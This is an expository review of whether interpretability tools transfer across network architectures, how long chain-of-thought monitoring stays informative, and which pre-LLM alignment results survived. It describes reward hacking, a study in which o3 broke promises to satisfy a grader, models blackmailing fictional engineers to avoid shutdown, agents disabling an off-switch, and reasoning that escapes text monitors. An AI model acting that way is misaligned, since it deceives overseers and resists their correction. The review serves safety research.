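Nobody can measure in advance how much alignment research would survive the replacement of today's AI systems, but researchers can try existing safety tools on networks that already differ from the transformer. They have done this most often with interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. They have also begun to ask how long they can rely on reading the reasoning that many models write out before answering.

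Such tools can transfer to a new network in three ways. Researchers may be able to repeat the same procedure on the new network, or they may find that the new network works in the same way as the old one. The most demanding kind of transfer is using a detector fitted to the old network on the new one without refitting. Most published experiments test the procedure, some test the findings, and very few test a fitted detector.

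### Four ways to look inside a network

In transformers and nearly all competing designs, each token has a list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Each layer reads the list and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most of their tools read or change it.

A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A high total might indicate that the network represents a statement as true. This works only if the network stores the information in a form that simple arithmetic can extract, and even then the network may not use that information.

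Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's behaviour. To make one, they average the residual stream over examples of a behaviour, such as flattery, and subtract the average over examples of its opposite. They then multiply this difference by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream while the model runs. They assume that the behaviour corresponds to roughly one direction in the residual stream, and that this direction has a similar effect in many contexts.

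A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the residual stream from a large dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. A common version minimises:

squared error of the rebuilt list + λ × total activation of the dictionary entries

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps most entries switched off. Researchers then look at the texts that switch on each entry and try to name the concept it stands for. The method assumes that the network represents concepts as lists of numbers and that only a few concepts are active at once.

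Circuit analysis is the most ambitious of the four, because it tries to trace which parts of a network produce an answer and in what order. Its main technique is activation patching. Suppose a model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball". Researchers run it again with Pelé's name, copy one internal state from the first run into the second, and calculate:

effect = (p patched − p Pelé) / (p Jordan − p Pelé)

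Here p is the probability of "basketball" in each run. If p is 0.6 for Jordan, 0.1 for Pelé and 0.4 after the copying, that one state restores 60 per cent of the difference.

Circuit analysis depends heavily on knowing a network's parts, and researchers developed much of it around attention heads. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a well-known example, the induction head, which works with another head to continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in a text, the pair makes the model predict B when A appears again. A network without attention may do the same job, but researchers would have to work out how from scratch.

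### First transfers to recurrent networks

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several tools on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* One was the tuned lens, which turns the residual stream at each layer into a guess at the next word. They expected it to transfer because it needs only layers that add to a running total, and it did. In both kinds of network, the guesses improved steadily from layer to layer.

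Steering also worked without changes, though somewhat less strongly. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. It hardly changed sycophancy in either model. Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent networks to be easier to steer because these networks compress their memory into a small state. Steering that state directly worked, but combining it with ordinary steering helped only slightly, probably because changing the residual stream already alters the state.

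Their experiment most relevant to alignment used models trained to answer wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, then tested whether the probes could pick out the right answers to hard questions with "Bob". A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Probe | Mamba | Similar transformer |
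|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The published summary also lists scores of 0.76 for Mamba and 0.52 for the transformer with one further method, but the 0.52 looks like an error because the transformer's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71. A related detector for unusual internal processing did slightly worse on Mamba, scoring 0.76 to 0.82 compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the transformer.

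The scores behind these averages varied widely by task. In both networks the probes scored about 0.92 on judging sentiment and about 0.5 on modular addition and squaring. Because the probes succeeded and failed on the same tasks in both networks, the failures seem to come from the probes or the tasks and have little to do with attention. But Paulo and colleagues fitted new probes to each network, so they did not test whether a transformer's probe would work on Mamba. They also left out circuit analysis.

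Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau studied some of the same questions in the same month in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). They applied activation patching to 400 facts in Mamba and compared it with Pythia, a transformer of the same size. In both models, the states that mattered most were at the last word of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last word of the prompt in later layers. A simple linear formula could recover more than half the answers for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba, and for 11 in Pythia. In this case, both the procedure and the findings transferred from transformers to Mamba.

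Editing facts took more adaptation. The usual method inserts a new fact by changing one matrix in a type of block that transformers use mainly at the subject's last word. Mamba has no such block, and Sen Sharma and colleagues found no other part that was active only at that point, so they had to try three matrices in every layer, with 2,000 edits. All three worked in some layers, and the matrix that produces each layer's output worked best.

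One method for studying transformers largely failed on Mamba. In a transformer, attention gives every pair of tokens its own weight, so researchers can stop one token from drawing on another and see what changes. Mamba blends earlier tokens together in its state, so Sen Sharma and colleagues could only stop a token from influencing all later tokens at once. They therefore could not isolate what the final token does.

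One proposed explanation is that the similarities come from the task the networks are trained on. A model that reads from left to right can't identify "Michael Jordan" until it reaches "Jordan", whatever its architecture. If so, changing how a model is trained could disrupt these findings more than changing its architecture.

### Hybrids have two memories

The 2024 experiments used purely recurrent models, but the leading open models with recurrent layers are hybrids that also use attention. A hybrid therefore has two memories, the attention cache and the recurrent state.

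Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, gave two small hybrid models a text, erased one of their two memories (the attention cache or the recurrent state), and then asked a question. The models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their accuracy at looking up exact items when they had only the attention cache, but got none right with only the recurrent state. The pattern reversed for instructions about how to answer. When the text told a model to reply only in a certain language, it kept 70 to 80 per cent of its accuracy with the recurrent state alone and about 1 per cent with the cache alone.

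Erasing a memory puts a model in a condition that doesn't normally occur, and that alone could cause some of these losses. So Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. The model took the fact from the first text and the language from the second in at least 99 per cent of cases.

A model with only its cache could correctly name the language it had been told to use, but would then answer in English. A safety tool that examined only the cache would find the instruction but could not tell whether the model would follow it. Tools that read the residual stream are less prone to this problem because both kinds of layer add their output to that stream.

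In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) copied states between puzzles instead of erasing anything. They gave twelve models, some hybrids and some transformers, puzzles such as "The ball belongs to Alice. Alice is in the garden. Where is the ball?" A model has to work out "Alice" before it can find "garden". The copying, known as activation patching, showed where the name was available and where the model used it. It worked in all twelve models, and in each an attention layer turned the name into a place. In a hybrid called Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95 per cent of that step, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use it. In the hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, the recurrent layers carried the name to the attention layer that used it.

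Afendulev and colleagues conclude that a hybrid can't look anything up in its recurrent state, but results from Kale and colleagues suggest that some can. When they wrote a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer, the answer shifted towards that fact in four of seven hybrids. They could not explain from architecture or training why the other three behaved differently.

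Both results can be true, because the shift was small, multiplying the odds of the new answer by only 1.3 to 2.7. If those odds start at 1 to 100, even the larger factor leaves the model giving a different answer about 97 times in 100, and a test that counts only correct answers could easily miss the shift. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested the hypothesis that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention. This hypothesis seems close enough to the truth to help researchers decide where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for guaranteeing that a model has no other route to a piece of information.

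Kale and colleagues also found a limitation of probes unrelated to recurrence. After an attention layer had used the name, the name lost some or all of its influence on the answer, but a probe could still read it in all twelve models. Someone relying on the probe would have thought the model was still using the name.

### Building a dictionary for the recurrent state

A standard sparse autoencoder can read a hybrid's residual stream, but it doesn't suit the recurrent state, which is a grid of numbers. In Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer that Qwen's hybrids use, each token changes the grid by adding the product of two lists. With 128 numbers in each list, the grid has 16,384 cells, but the 256 numbers in the two lists are enough to describe the addition.

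In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) built a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries have the same form as these additions, so an entry can directly replace one. Young tested the entries by swapping one in for one of the model's own additions and checking whether the output stayed closer to the original than when the addition was deleted. This is a low bar, since an entry only has to do better than deletion.

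| Test | Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Entry does better than deletion | 92.4% of positions | Mamba-2: 88.1%; RWKV-7: 45.3%; Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters: 48% |
| Formula predicts the effect of an entry (R², where 1 is perfect) | 0.98 | Mamba-2: −0.07; Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters: −0.05 |
| Editing the state makes a chosen, moderately unlikely word appear | Rises from 33.3% to 100% | Mamba-2: no improvement in 3,600 trials |

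The replacement test worked on Mamba-2 only after Young redesigned the entries to match how Mamba-2 updates its state. But it failed on a larger model with the same kind of recurrent layer as the model on which it had worked best. So a tool can fail on a larger model even when the architecture stays the same.

The failure on the larger Qwen model also undermines a common measure of a dictionary's quality, its reconstruction error. The larger model's dictionary reconstructed the model's state more accurately than the smaller model's dictionary did, yet its entries could not substitute for what the model wrote. Low error shows that a dictionary can copy the state, but researchers need a separate test of whether its entries match the components the model uses.

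### Changing the training but keeping the transformer

Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden words, but many still use a transformer. This makes them a good test of what happens to interpretability when developers change mainly the training.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA. To adapt the method, they had to choose whether to collect training data from hidden or visible words, and to reapply steering at each of the 30 steps in which a model filled in its text. The autoencoders then produced features that people could interpret. Those trained on a base model also remained usable after further training taught the model to follow instructions, which is one of the few cases where a fitted tool still worked after the network changed.

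Steering often worked better in diffusion models than in ordinary language models. Wang and colleagues scored it by how strongly the intended concept appeared, adjusted for fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, the best score was 0.38 for Dream, a diffusion model, and −0.02 for Qwen2.5, an ordinary model. In a middle layer, Qwen2.5 did slightly better, with 0.14 to Dream's 0.11. The comparison favours diffusion, though, because 30 repeated interventions give steering more chances to work. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have paid less attention to diffusion models, so some failures may not have been found yet.

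Circuits changed much more. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two ordinary models that other researchers had converted to diffusion by further training. For each task, they identified the 1,000 most influential connections before and after conversion. The numbers of shared connections below follow from their overlap scores. Average depth is the layer around which the influential connections centre.

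| Task | Shared connections, Qwen pair | Shared connections, LLaMA pair | Average depth, Qwen pair | Average depth, LLaMA pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who received something | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Give a later year than the one stated | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill a gap in a passage | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

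Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the old pathways when a model can find the answer by reading from left to right, as in the first two tasks, and reorganises them when the answer depends on the whole text. The depth figures support this well, but the connections do so less well, since the Qwen pair kept more connections for filling a gap than for naming a person, and the LLaMA pair lost about 90 per cent of its connections for the task with years.

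More than half the influential connections changed in every case. A map of the original model's circuits would therefore be a poor guide to the converted one, even though the architecture is nearly the same. By contrast, Sen Sharma and colleagues found factual recall in similar places in two very different architectures that had both learned to predict the next word. This fits their suggestion that training matters more than architecture, but the two results are hard to compare. They compared broad regions of a network, while Kong and colleagues compared individual connections. Individual connections would probably also change during ordinary further training, and we would need to know by how much before attributing the whole difference to diffusion.

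### Do different networks learn the same things?

Alignment tools would be much easier to transfer between networks if different networks represented the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models' internal representations converge as the models become more capable, because they are all learning about the same world.

They measured this by comparing neighbours. If "dog" is close to "wolf" and "cat" in one network's numbers, it should be close to them in another's, even if the numbers differ. The score is the average share of nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. More capable language models matched vision models better, which supports the hypothesis. But the best score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they say it is unclear whether this indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement.

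Two models can have similar internal representations that are not interchangeable. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) describes a way to steer one model with internal states from another of a different architecture. The method requires a mapping between the two models' states, learned from examples that both have processed. A single linear mapping with a constant shift is enough, so the two models must have a good deal in common. But researchers need access to the new model to learn the mapping, and once they have access, they could often fit a new probe instead.

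There is also direct evidence of differences between architectures. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a small Mamba model with a small Pythia transformer, and reports that Mamba groups its features in ways specific to its architecture. However, the transformer's dictionary had 32,768 entries to Mamba's 12,288, and the models also differed in size. The paper acknowledges the dictionary mismatch but argues that Mamba's grouping is too structured for the mismatch to explain it.

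A more basic problem with comparing dictionaries is that their entries depend on the random starting point of training. When Young trained the same dictionary on the same model from different starting points, fewer than 1 per cent of the entries closely matched, although the number of entries in each broad class was fairly stable. A mismatch between the dictionaries of two models is therefore weak evidence that the models differ. Even a carefully labelled dictionary may be only one of many possible ways to divide up a model's concepts.

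The hypothesis is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for avoiding new work. Researchers can reasonably expect a new language model to hold readable information about truth or sentiment, but a dictionary or circuit map made for an earlier model probably won't locate it.

### Why written reasoning can reveal what a model is doing

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of trouble. In July 2025, a large group of researchers from competing laboratories, universities and safety organisations assessed this method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues). They called it a new and fragile opportunity and recommended using it alongside other safety methods.

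They gave two reasons why it works. One is that a transformer needs to write to do long calculations. Information moves only upwards through its layers, so a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can chain up to 60,000 steps. The results can return to the first layer only as text, so the model has to write out some of its work if the problem is hard enough.

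The other reason is habit. Models learned to write from people, so they tend to explain themselves in ordinary language even when they don't need to. This reason is less dependable because later training can change the habit.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that several developments could make a model's written reasoning less informative. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself may be worse, since a model can learn to write acceptable text without changing what it does. New architectures might let models reason without text. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release a model.

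The same text monitor could read the reasoning of a transformer, a hybrid or a purely recurrent model, because it doesn't depend on the kind of layers that produced the text. The argument that a model has to write out its reasoning is a little weaker for recurrent layers, because their state can pass results forward without text. But as Paulo and colleagues explain, Mamba and RWKV restrict how the state changes so that developers can train them in parallel. That restriction also limits how much step-by-step work the state can do.

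Diffusion models are a harder case because they can settle parts of a passage in any order. A model might decide its answer before it writes the reasoning that appears above it. *Steering Without Breaking* points out that the finished text doesn't show when each of its features was settled. A monitor would need to see the intermediate steps of generation.

### Reasoning in vectors

Researchers have already built models that reason without words. Normally, a language model chooses a word and reads it back as its next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an ordinary small transformer, to skip the word and read back the list of numbers from its last layer. They called the method Coconut.

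A model's internal list of numbers can hold far more information than a word. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, so each token carries at most 15.6 bits. Its internal list has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits if each is stored in 16 bits. A model can use the extra room to keep several possible next steps open instead of committing to one.

On a logic test that required searching through many possibilities, Coconut got 97.0 per cent right, compared with 77.5 for written reasoning, and it used fewer steps. On school mathematics it did worse, scoring 34.1 per cent against 42.9. Training was also slower, because the internal steps had to be computed one at a time, whereas a model can learn from all the words of a written explanation at once. Slower training gives developers a commercial reason to keep using text, but that reason would disappear if somebody found a faster method.

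*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) instead changes the architecture. Its model has 3.5 billion parameters and can run the same group of layers many times before it produces each word. This removes the fixed limit on how many steps a model can take without writing.

### Where monitoring stands in late 2026

Written reasoning is becoming less informative in models that still produce it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

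A model that gets better at using its existing layers can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. This would be enough to explain the result, though an unpublished design change may also have contributed.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its plans partly for this reason. It used to focus on a long-term attempt to break networks down completely into parts people can understand. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. It also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A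 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

Some of the newer tools also assume less about a network's parts. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how small changes at a layer affect the output, averages this over many texts, and uses the result to read out the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar internal states and discards groups that give poor readings. Each version reduces to one linear map per layer, and nothing in the calculation requires attention heads. It should therefore be possible to compute such a lens for a hybrid, though that doesn't show how well the lens would work.

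Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own internal states into ordinary text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. This could partly replace a chain of thought that has become less informative. But a model produces the translation too, and it may be fluent but wrong. *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of May and June* recommends the method as a source of hypotheses to check by other means, and says it should already be part of audits before release.

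### Which assumptions depend on architecture, and which on training

The experiments give a fairly clear answer for some assumptions, and only a plausible one for others.

| What the tool assumes | What could make it false | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of tokens has its own weight | Architecture | Researchers could not block single links in Mamba |
| Memory has a separate entry for each token | Architecture | Recurrent states needed a new kind of dictionary |
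| Layers add their output to a residual stream | Architecture, but most current challengers keep this feature | Steering and the tuned lens worked on Mamba and RWKV, and probes worked on Mamba |
| A task keeps using the same connections | Training | Most influential connections changed when models were converted to diffusion |
| The model reasons in readable text | Mostly training | GPT-2 learned to reason in vectors with its layers unchanged |
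| Weights stay fixed after the tool is fitted | Training | Dictionaries survived instruction training in a diffusion model, but continual learning is untested |

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues listed reasoning in vectors among the risks from new architectures. Coconut suggests that the risk is closer, because a developer could retrain an existing transformer to reason this way. A developer could also move to a recurrent hybrid and keep written reasoning almost unchanged. Forecasts of when the transformer will be replaced are therefore a poor guide to how long text monitoring will last. That depends more on what developers choose to reward and how much their models can do in a single pass through the layers.

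When a network is replaced, the work needed to rebuild the tools that examine its internals depends on how detailed those tools are. The most detailed knowledge of the old network is the least likely to apply to the new one. A new probe needs some labelled examples and little computing power, so losing an old one hardly matters. A labelled dictionary takes much longer to replace, and a circuit analysis may have to start again.

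Continual learning would be the biggest threat to fitted tools such as probes. Nobody knows how quickly a probe would become unreliable if the model's weights changed every day. Researchers could find out without waiting for a new paradigm by training an ordinary model further, saving copies at regular points, and testing the same probe on each copy.

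## Alignment work from before large language models

Alignment research has already changed setting once. In 2017 much of it used programs that learned to play video games or control simulated robots, and within about five years its main subject was language models. This change is a natural experiment, since we can look back and see which of the older results people kept using. It is only one case, though, and a fairly mild one, because both kinds of system were neural networks trained with reinforcement learning.

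### Five problems and a cleaning robot

A widely cited list of problems from before the change comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going round it takes longer.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes.
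- **Scalable oversight:** people can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional checks.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues discussed only the kinds of machine learning common at the time, but they expected similar problems in other kinds of AI and were right about at least reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of their five problems to real cases, but also looked for aspects of those cases that the original list had missed.

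### Learning from human preferences

One suggestion in the 2016 list was to train a model to predict reward, so that a system could learn from only a few human judgements. Amodei and colleagues proposed Atari video games as a place to try it. A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did something very close to this. They used one network to choose actions and another, the reward model, to predict how much a person would like the result. Three processes ran at the same time:

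1. The agent played, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair.
3. Another algorithm adjusted the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

The reward model turns its predictions into a probability that the person will prefer clip A to clip B:

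P(A preferred) = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

If the predicted rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, the probability that the person chooses A is 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random one time in ten, which lowers the probability to 71 per cent. If the person chooses B, training raises B's predicted reward and lowers A's.

With 700 human comparisons per task, training on human preferences nearly matched training on the true reward in simulated robotics. Results on Atari were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons, and the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. But a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip. Those comparisons took less than an hour.

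Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method to GPT-2. The Atari agents had started from random behaviour, whereas GPT-2 could already write fluently, and training it hard on a reward model could destroy that ability. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

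Suppose the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write a certain summary. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1, the value used for news articles, the summary loses 0.3 points. This deduction, called a KL penalty, keeps the model close to ordinary writing, where the reward model's predictions are more reliable.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to GPT-3 and a wide range of customers' requests, and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained the model on human-written answers before using comparisons, much as *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had combined demonstrations with comparisons in games.

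| | Games and robots, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Untrained network | Model trained on web text | GPT-3, then human-written answers |
| What people judged | Pairs of short clips | Sets of four texts | Rankings of several answers |
| Human judgements | 700 to 5,500 comparisons per task | 5,000 to 60,000 comparisons per task | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
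| When people judged | Throughout training | Before or throughout training | Mostly before reinforcement learning |
| Penalty for leaving the starting point | No | Yes | Yes |

The core of the method stayed the same throughout. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning raises the predicted reward. This held even as the architecture changed from convolutional networks in the Atari agents to a transformer in GPT-2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account from August, still describes a reward model with a KL penalty as typical.

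People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the 2017 method, because InstructGPT also learned from human-written answers. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example conversations. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, disputes this in *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research. He cites people's preference for the small model over the large one, which he describes as trained on example answers. But Ouyang and colleagues report that result for plain GPT-3, so it can't separate the effect of comparisons from that of examples.

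### From reward hacking to reward-seeking

Reward hacking is older than deep learning. Amodei and colleagues mention a program that was meant to evolve a circuit that kept time, but instead evolved a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They traced such failures to general causes, one of which is that designers often have to reward something that only correlates with success. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses can pour the bleach down the drain.

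Learning from preferences did not remove the problem, because a system can exploit a reward model too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. The reward model had not been trained on this behaviour and couldn't penalise it. Collecting new comparisons during training helped.

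Ziegler and colleagues found something similar in language. Their best summariser copied whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. The raters who compared summaries had been told to penalise mistakes, and looking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy. They preferred the model's news summaries to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time. The result was partly a success, since 29 of the 30 news summaries that the researchers checked were accurate. But the model had learned what the raters rewarded, which was only part of what makes a summary good.

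Later work measured how such failures develop. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), summaries improved at first as training raised the predicted reward, then got worse, until higher predicted reward went with lower human preference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the reward model used in training with a second, "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. In these experiments the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the damage, but at a given distance from the starting point, a model trained with the penalty was no better than one trained without it. A safeguard can therefore remain in use for years without solving the problem it addresses.

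Recent models can also recognise that a grader, an automated process, is scoring their outputs. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, studied how much this affects what models do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-aligned one while the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want.

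Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A reward-seeking model would break the promise more often in the first case, while a model that followed its developers would do so more often in the second.

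| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the later version was simply better at absorbing documents. They used coding tasks and documents about pairs of authorities that did not include the grader. The model's sensitivity to those documents changed little during training, while its sensitivity to the grader rose. The evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more reward-seeking is therefore fairly good. It doesn't show how the released o3 would behave, because these versions had received no safety training.

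The remedies that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 have had mixed success. One was to prevent an agent from learning how its reward is produced, which is much harder with a model that can read about graders in its training data. Another was to set "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that an honest agent would leave alone. Developers now use many tests of this kind, often called honeypots. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire, and Højmark and colleagues found models that treated a stated grader preference as a trap.

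### Grid worlds and side effects

Other research from the same period has been used much less in language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small tests in which an agent moves around a grid. Each test has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score for safe performance. In one test, a box blocks the way to the goal. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this test, the agent earns 45 points but has a hidden score of 35 if it pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. Pushing the box aside takes longer and scores 43 on both measures.

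A penalty for side effects is meant to make the agent choose the longer route without anyone mentioning boxes. The general form is:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (change that the agent caused)

Here, any penalty of more than 2 points for trapping the box is enough. The hard part is defining the change the agent caused. If we compare the world with how it began, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. If we compare it with a world in which the agent did nothing, we have to decide what doing nothing means for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

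Researchers developed better measures of impact. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna discussed two of her papers, one based on which states an agent can still reach and the other on which future tasks it could still do. Alex Turner proposed penalising changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. His index of posts on *impact regularization* lists 22 items, the newest from June 2021. One researcher's index is weak evidence about a field, but it is consistent with reports on how developers train language models, which discuss preferences and reward models far more than measures of impact.

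A likely reason is that these measures need a list of the possible states of the world and a way to compare them. A grid world has both. An AI agent that reorganises a company's files makes thousands of changes, nearly all wanted, and no obvious formula identifies the one deletion that somebody will regret. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about what people mind, so developers can tell them to be careful, an instruction that an Atari agent could not have interpreted.

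The KL penalty resembles a side-effect penalty because both penalize a system for moving away from a baseline. But the KL penalty measures changes in the model's behaviour instead of changes in the world, and Ziegler and colleagues took it from earlier work on language and music.

Supporters of this research can reply that they meant it for later systems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* says its long-term problems might matter less until someone builds powerful general AI. Lack of use by 2022 would then prove little. The reply is fair, but it could excuse any unused result indefinitely unless supporters name the kind of system that should make the work useful.

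Language-model agents are a reasonable candidate, and researchers have begun testing them in grid worlds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the nine original tests as text and gave them to four models. In a test where a shortcut is punished only when a supervisor is present, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened.

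These results need careful interpretation because the prompts did not tell the models what the task was, and a model can't deliberately cheat on an objective it doesn't know. In a boat-racing test, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. Some good scores were also accidental. One model did well on a test of whether it would accept being switched off only because it mistook the switch-off square for an object to collect. The tests carried over as an easy way to expose the difference between a visible reward and a hidden goal, which researchers can seldom do with commercial models. The methods that solved these tests for older agents have not had a comparable revival.

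### The theory of idealised agents

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, whatever it is made of. The best-known group in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of its problems is how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. The difficulty appears even in a grid world. In the version used in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications*, an agent scores 42 if it walks straight to the goal and nobody interrupts it, but there is a 50 per cent chance of an interruption. If it first makes a detour to disable the switch, it scores 38 for certain. Disabling the switch pays on average whenever an interrupted run would score less than 34:

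0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 34 = 38

This calculation doesn't depend on the agent's architecture, and the problem now occurs in language models. In tests by Anthropic, models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. But the theory has been much more useful for describing the problem than for solving it, since developers have responded mainly with better training data and tests rather than a design derived from the theory.

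MIRI's researchers did not promise early applications. Ngo reports that in 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI described the work as asking what we still couldn't solve if the challenge were much simpler. A 2018 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, warned readers against drawing direct links from the research to its uses. By that standard, it is too early to call the theory a failure, and Ngo now hopes to use it to align neural networks. Ouyang and colleagues thought working on real products gave them a feedback loop that theory and small artificial tests lacked. They also said they wanted methods for future systems, so the two groups disagreed mainly about how to prepare for those systems.

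### What the survivors share

Neither addressing a general problem nor assuming little about the network distinguishes the work that survived from the rest, though both might seem to explain why it survived.

| Research | Assumptions about the network | What it needs from the setting | Commercial value so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from preferences | Developers can train it on a reward | People who can compare outputs | High |
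| Study of reward hacking | Developers train it on an imperfect score | A way to notice the cheating | Moderate, since cheating spoils products |
| Grid-world tests | It can choose moves on a board | Very little | Low |
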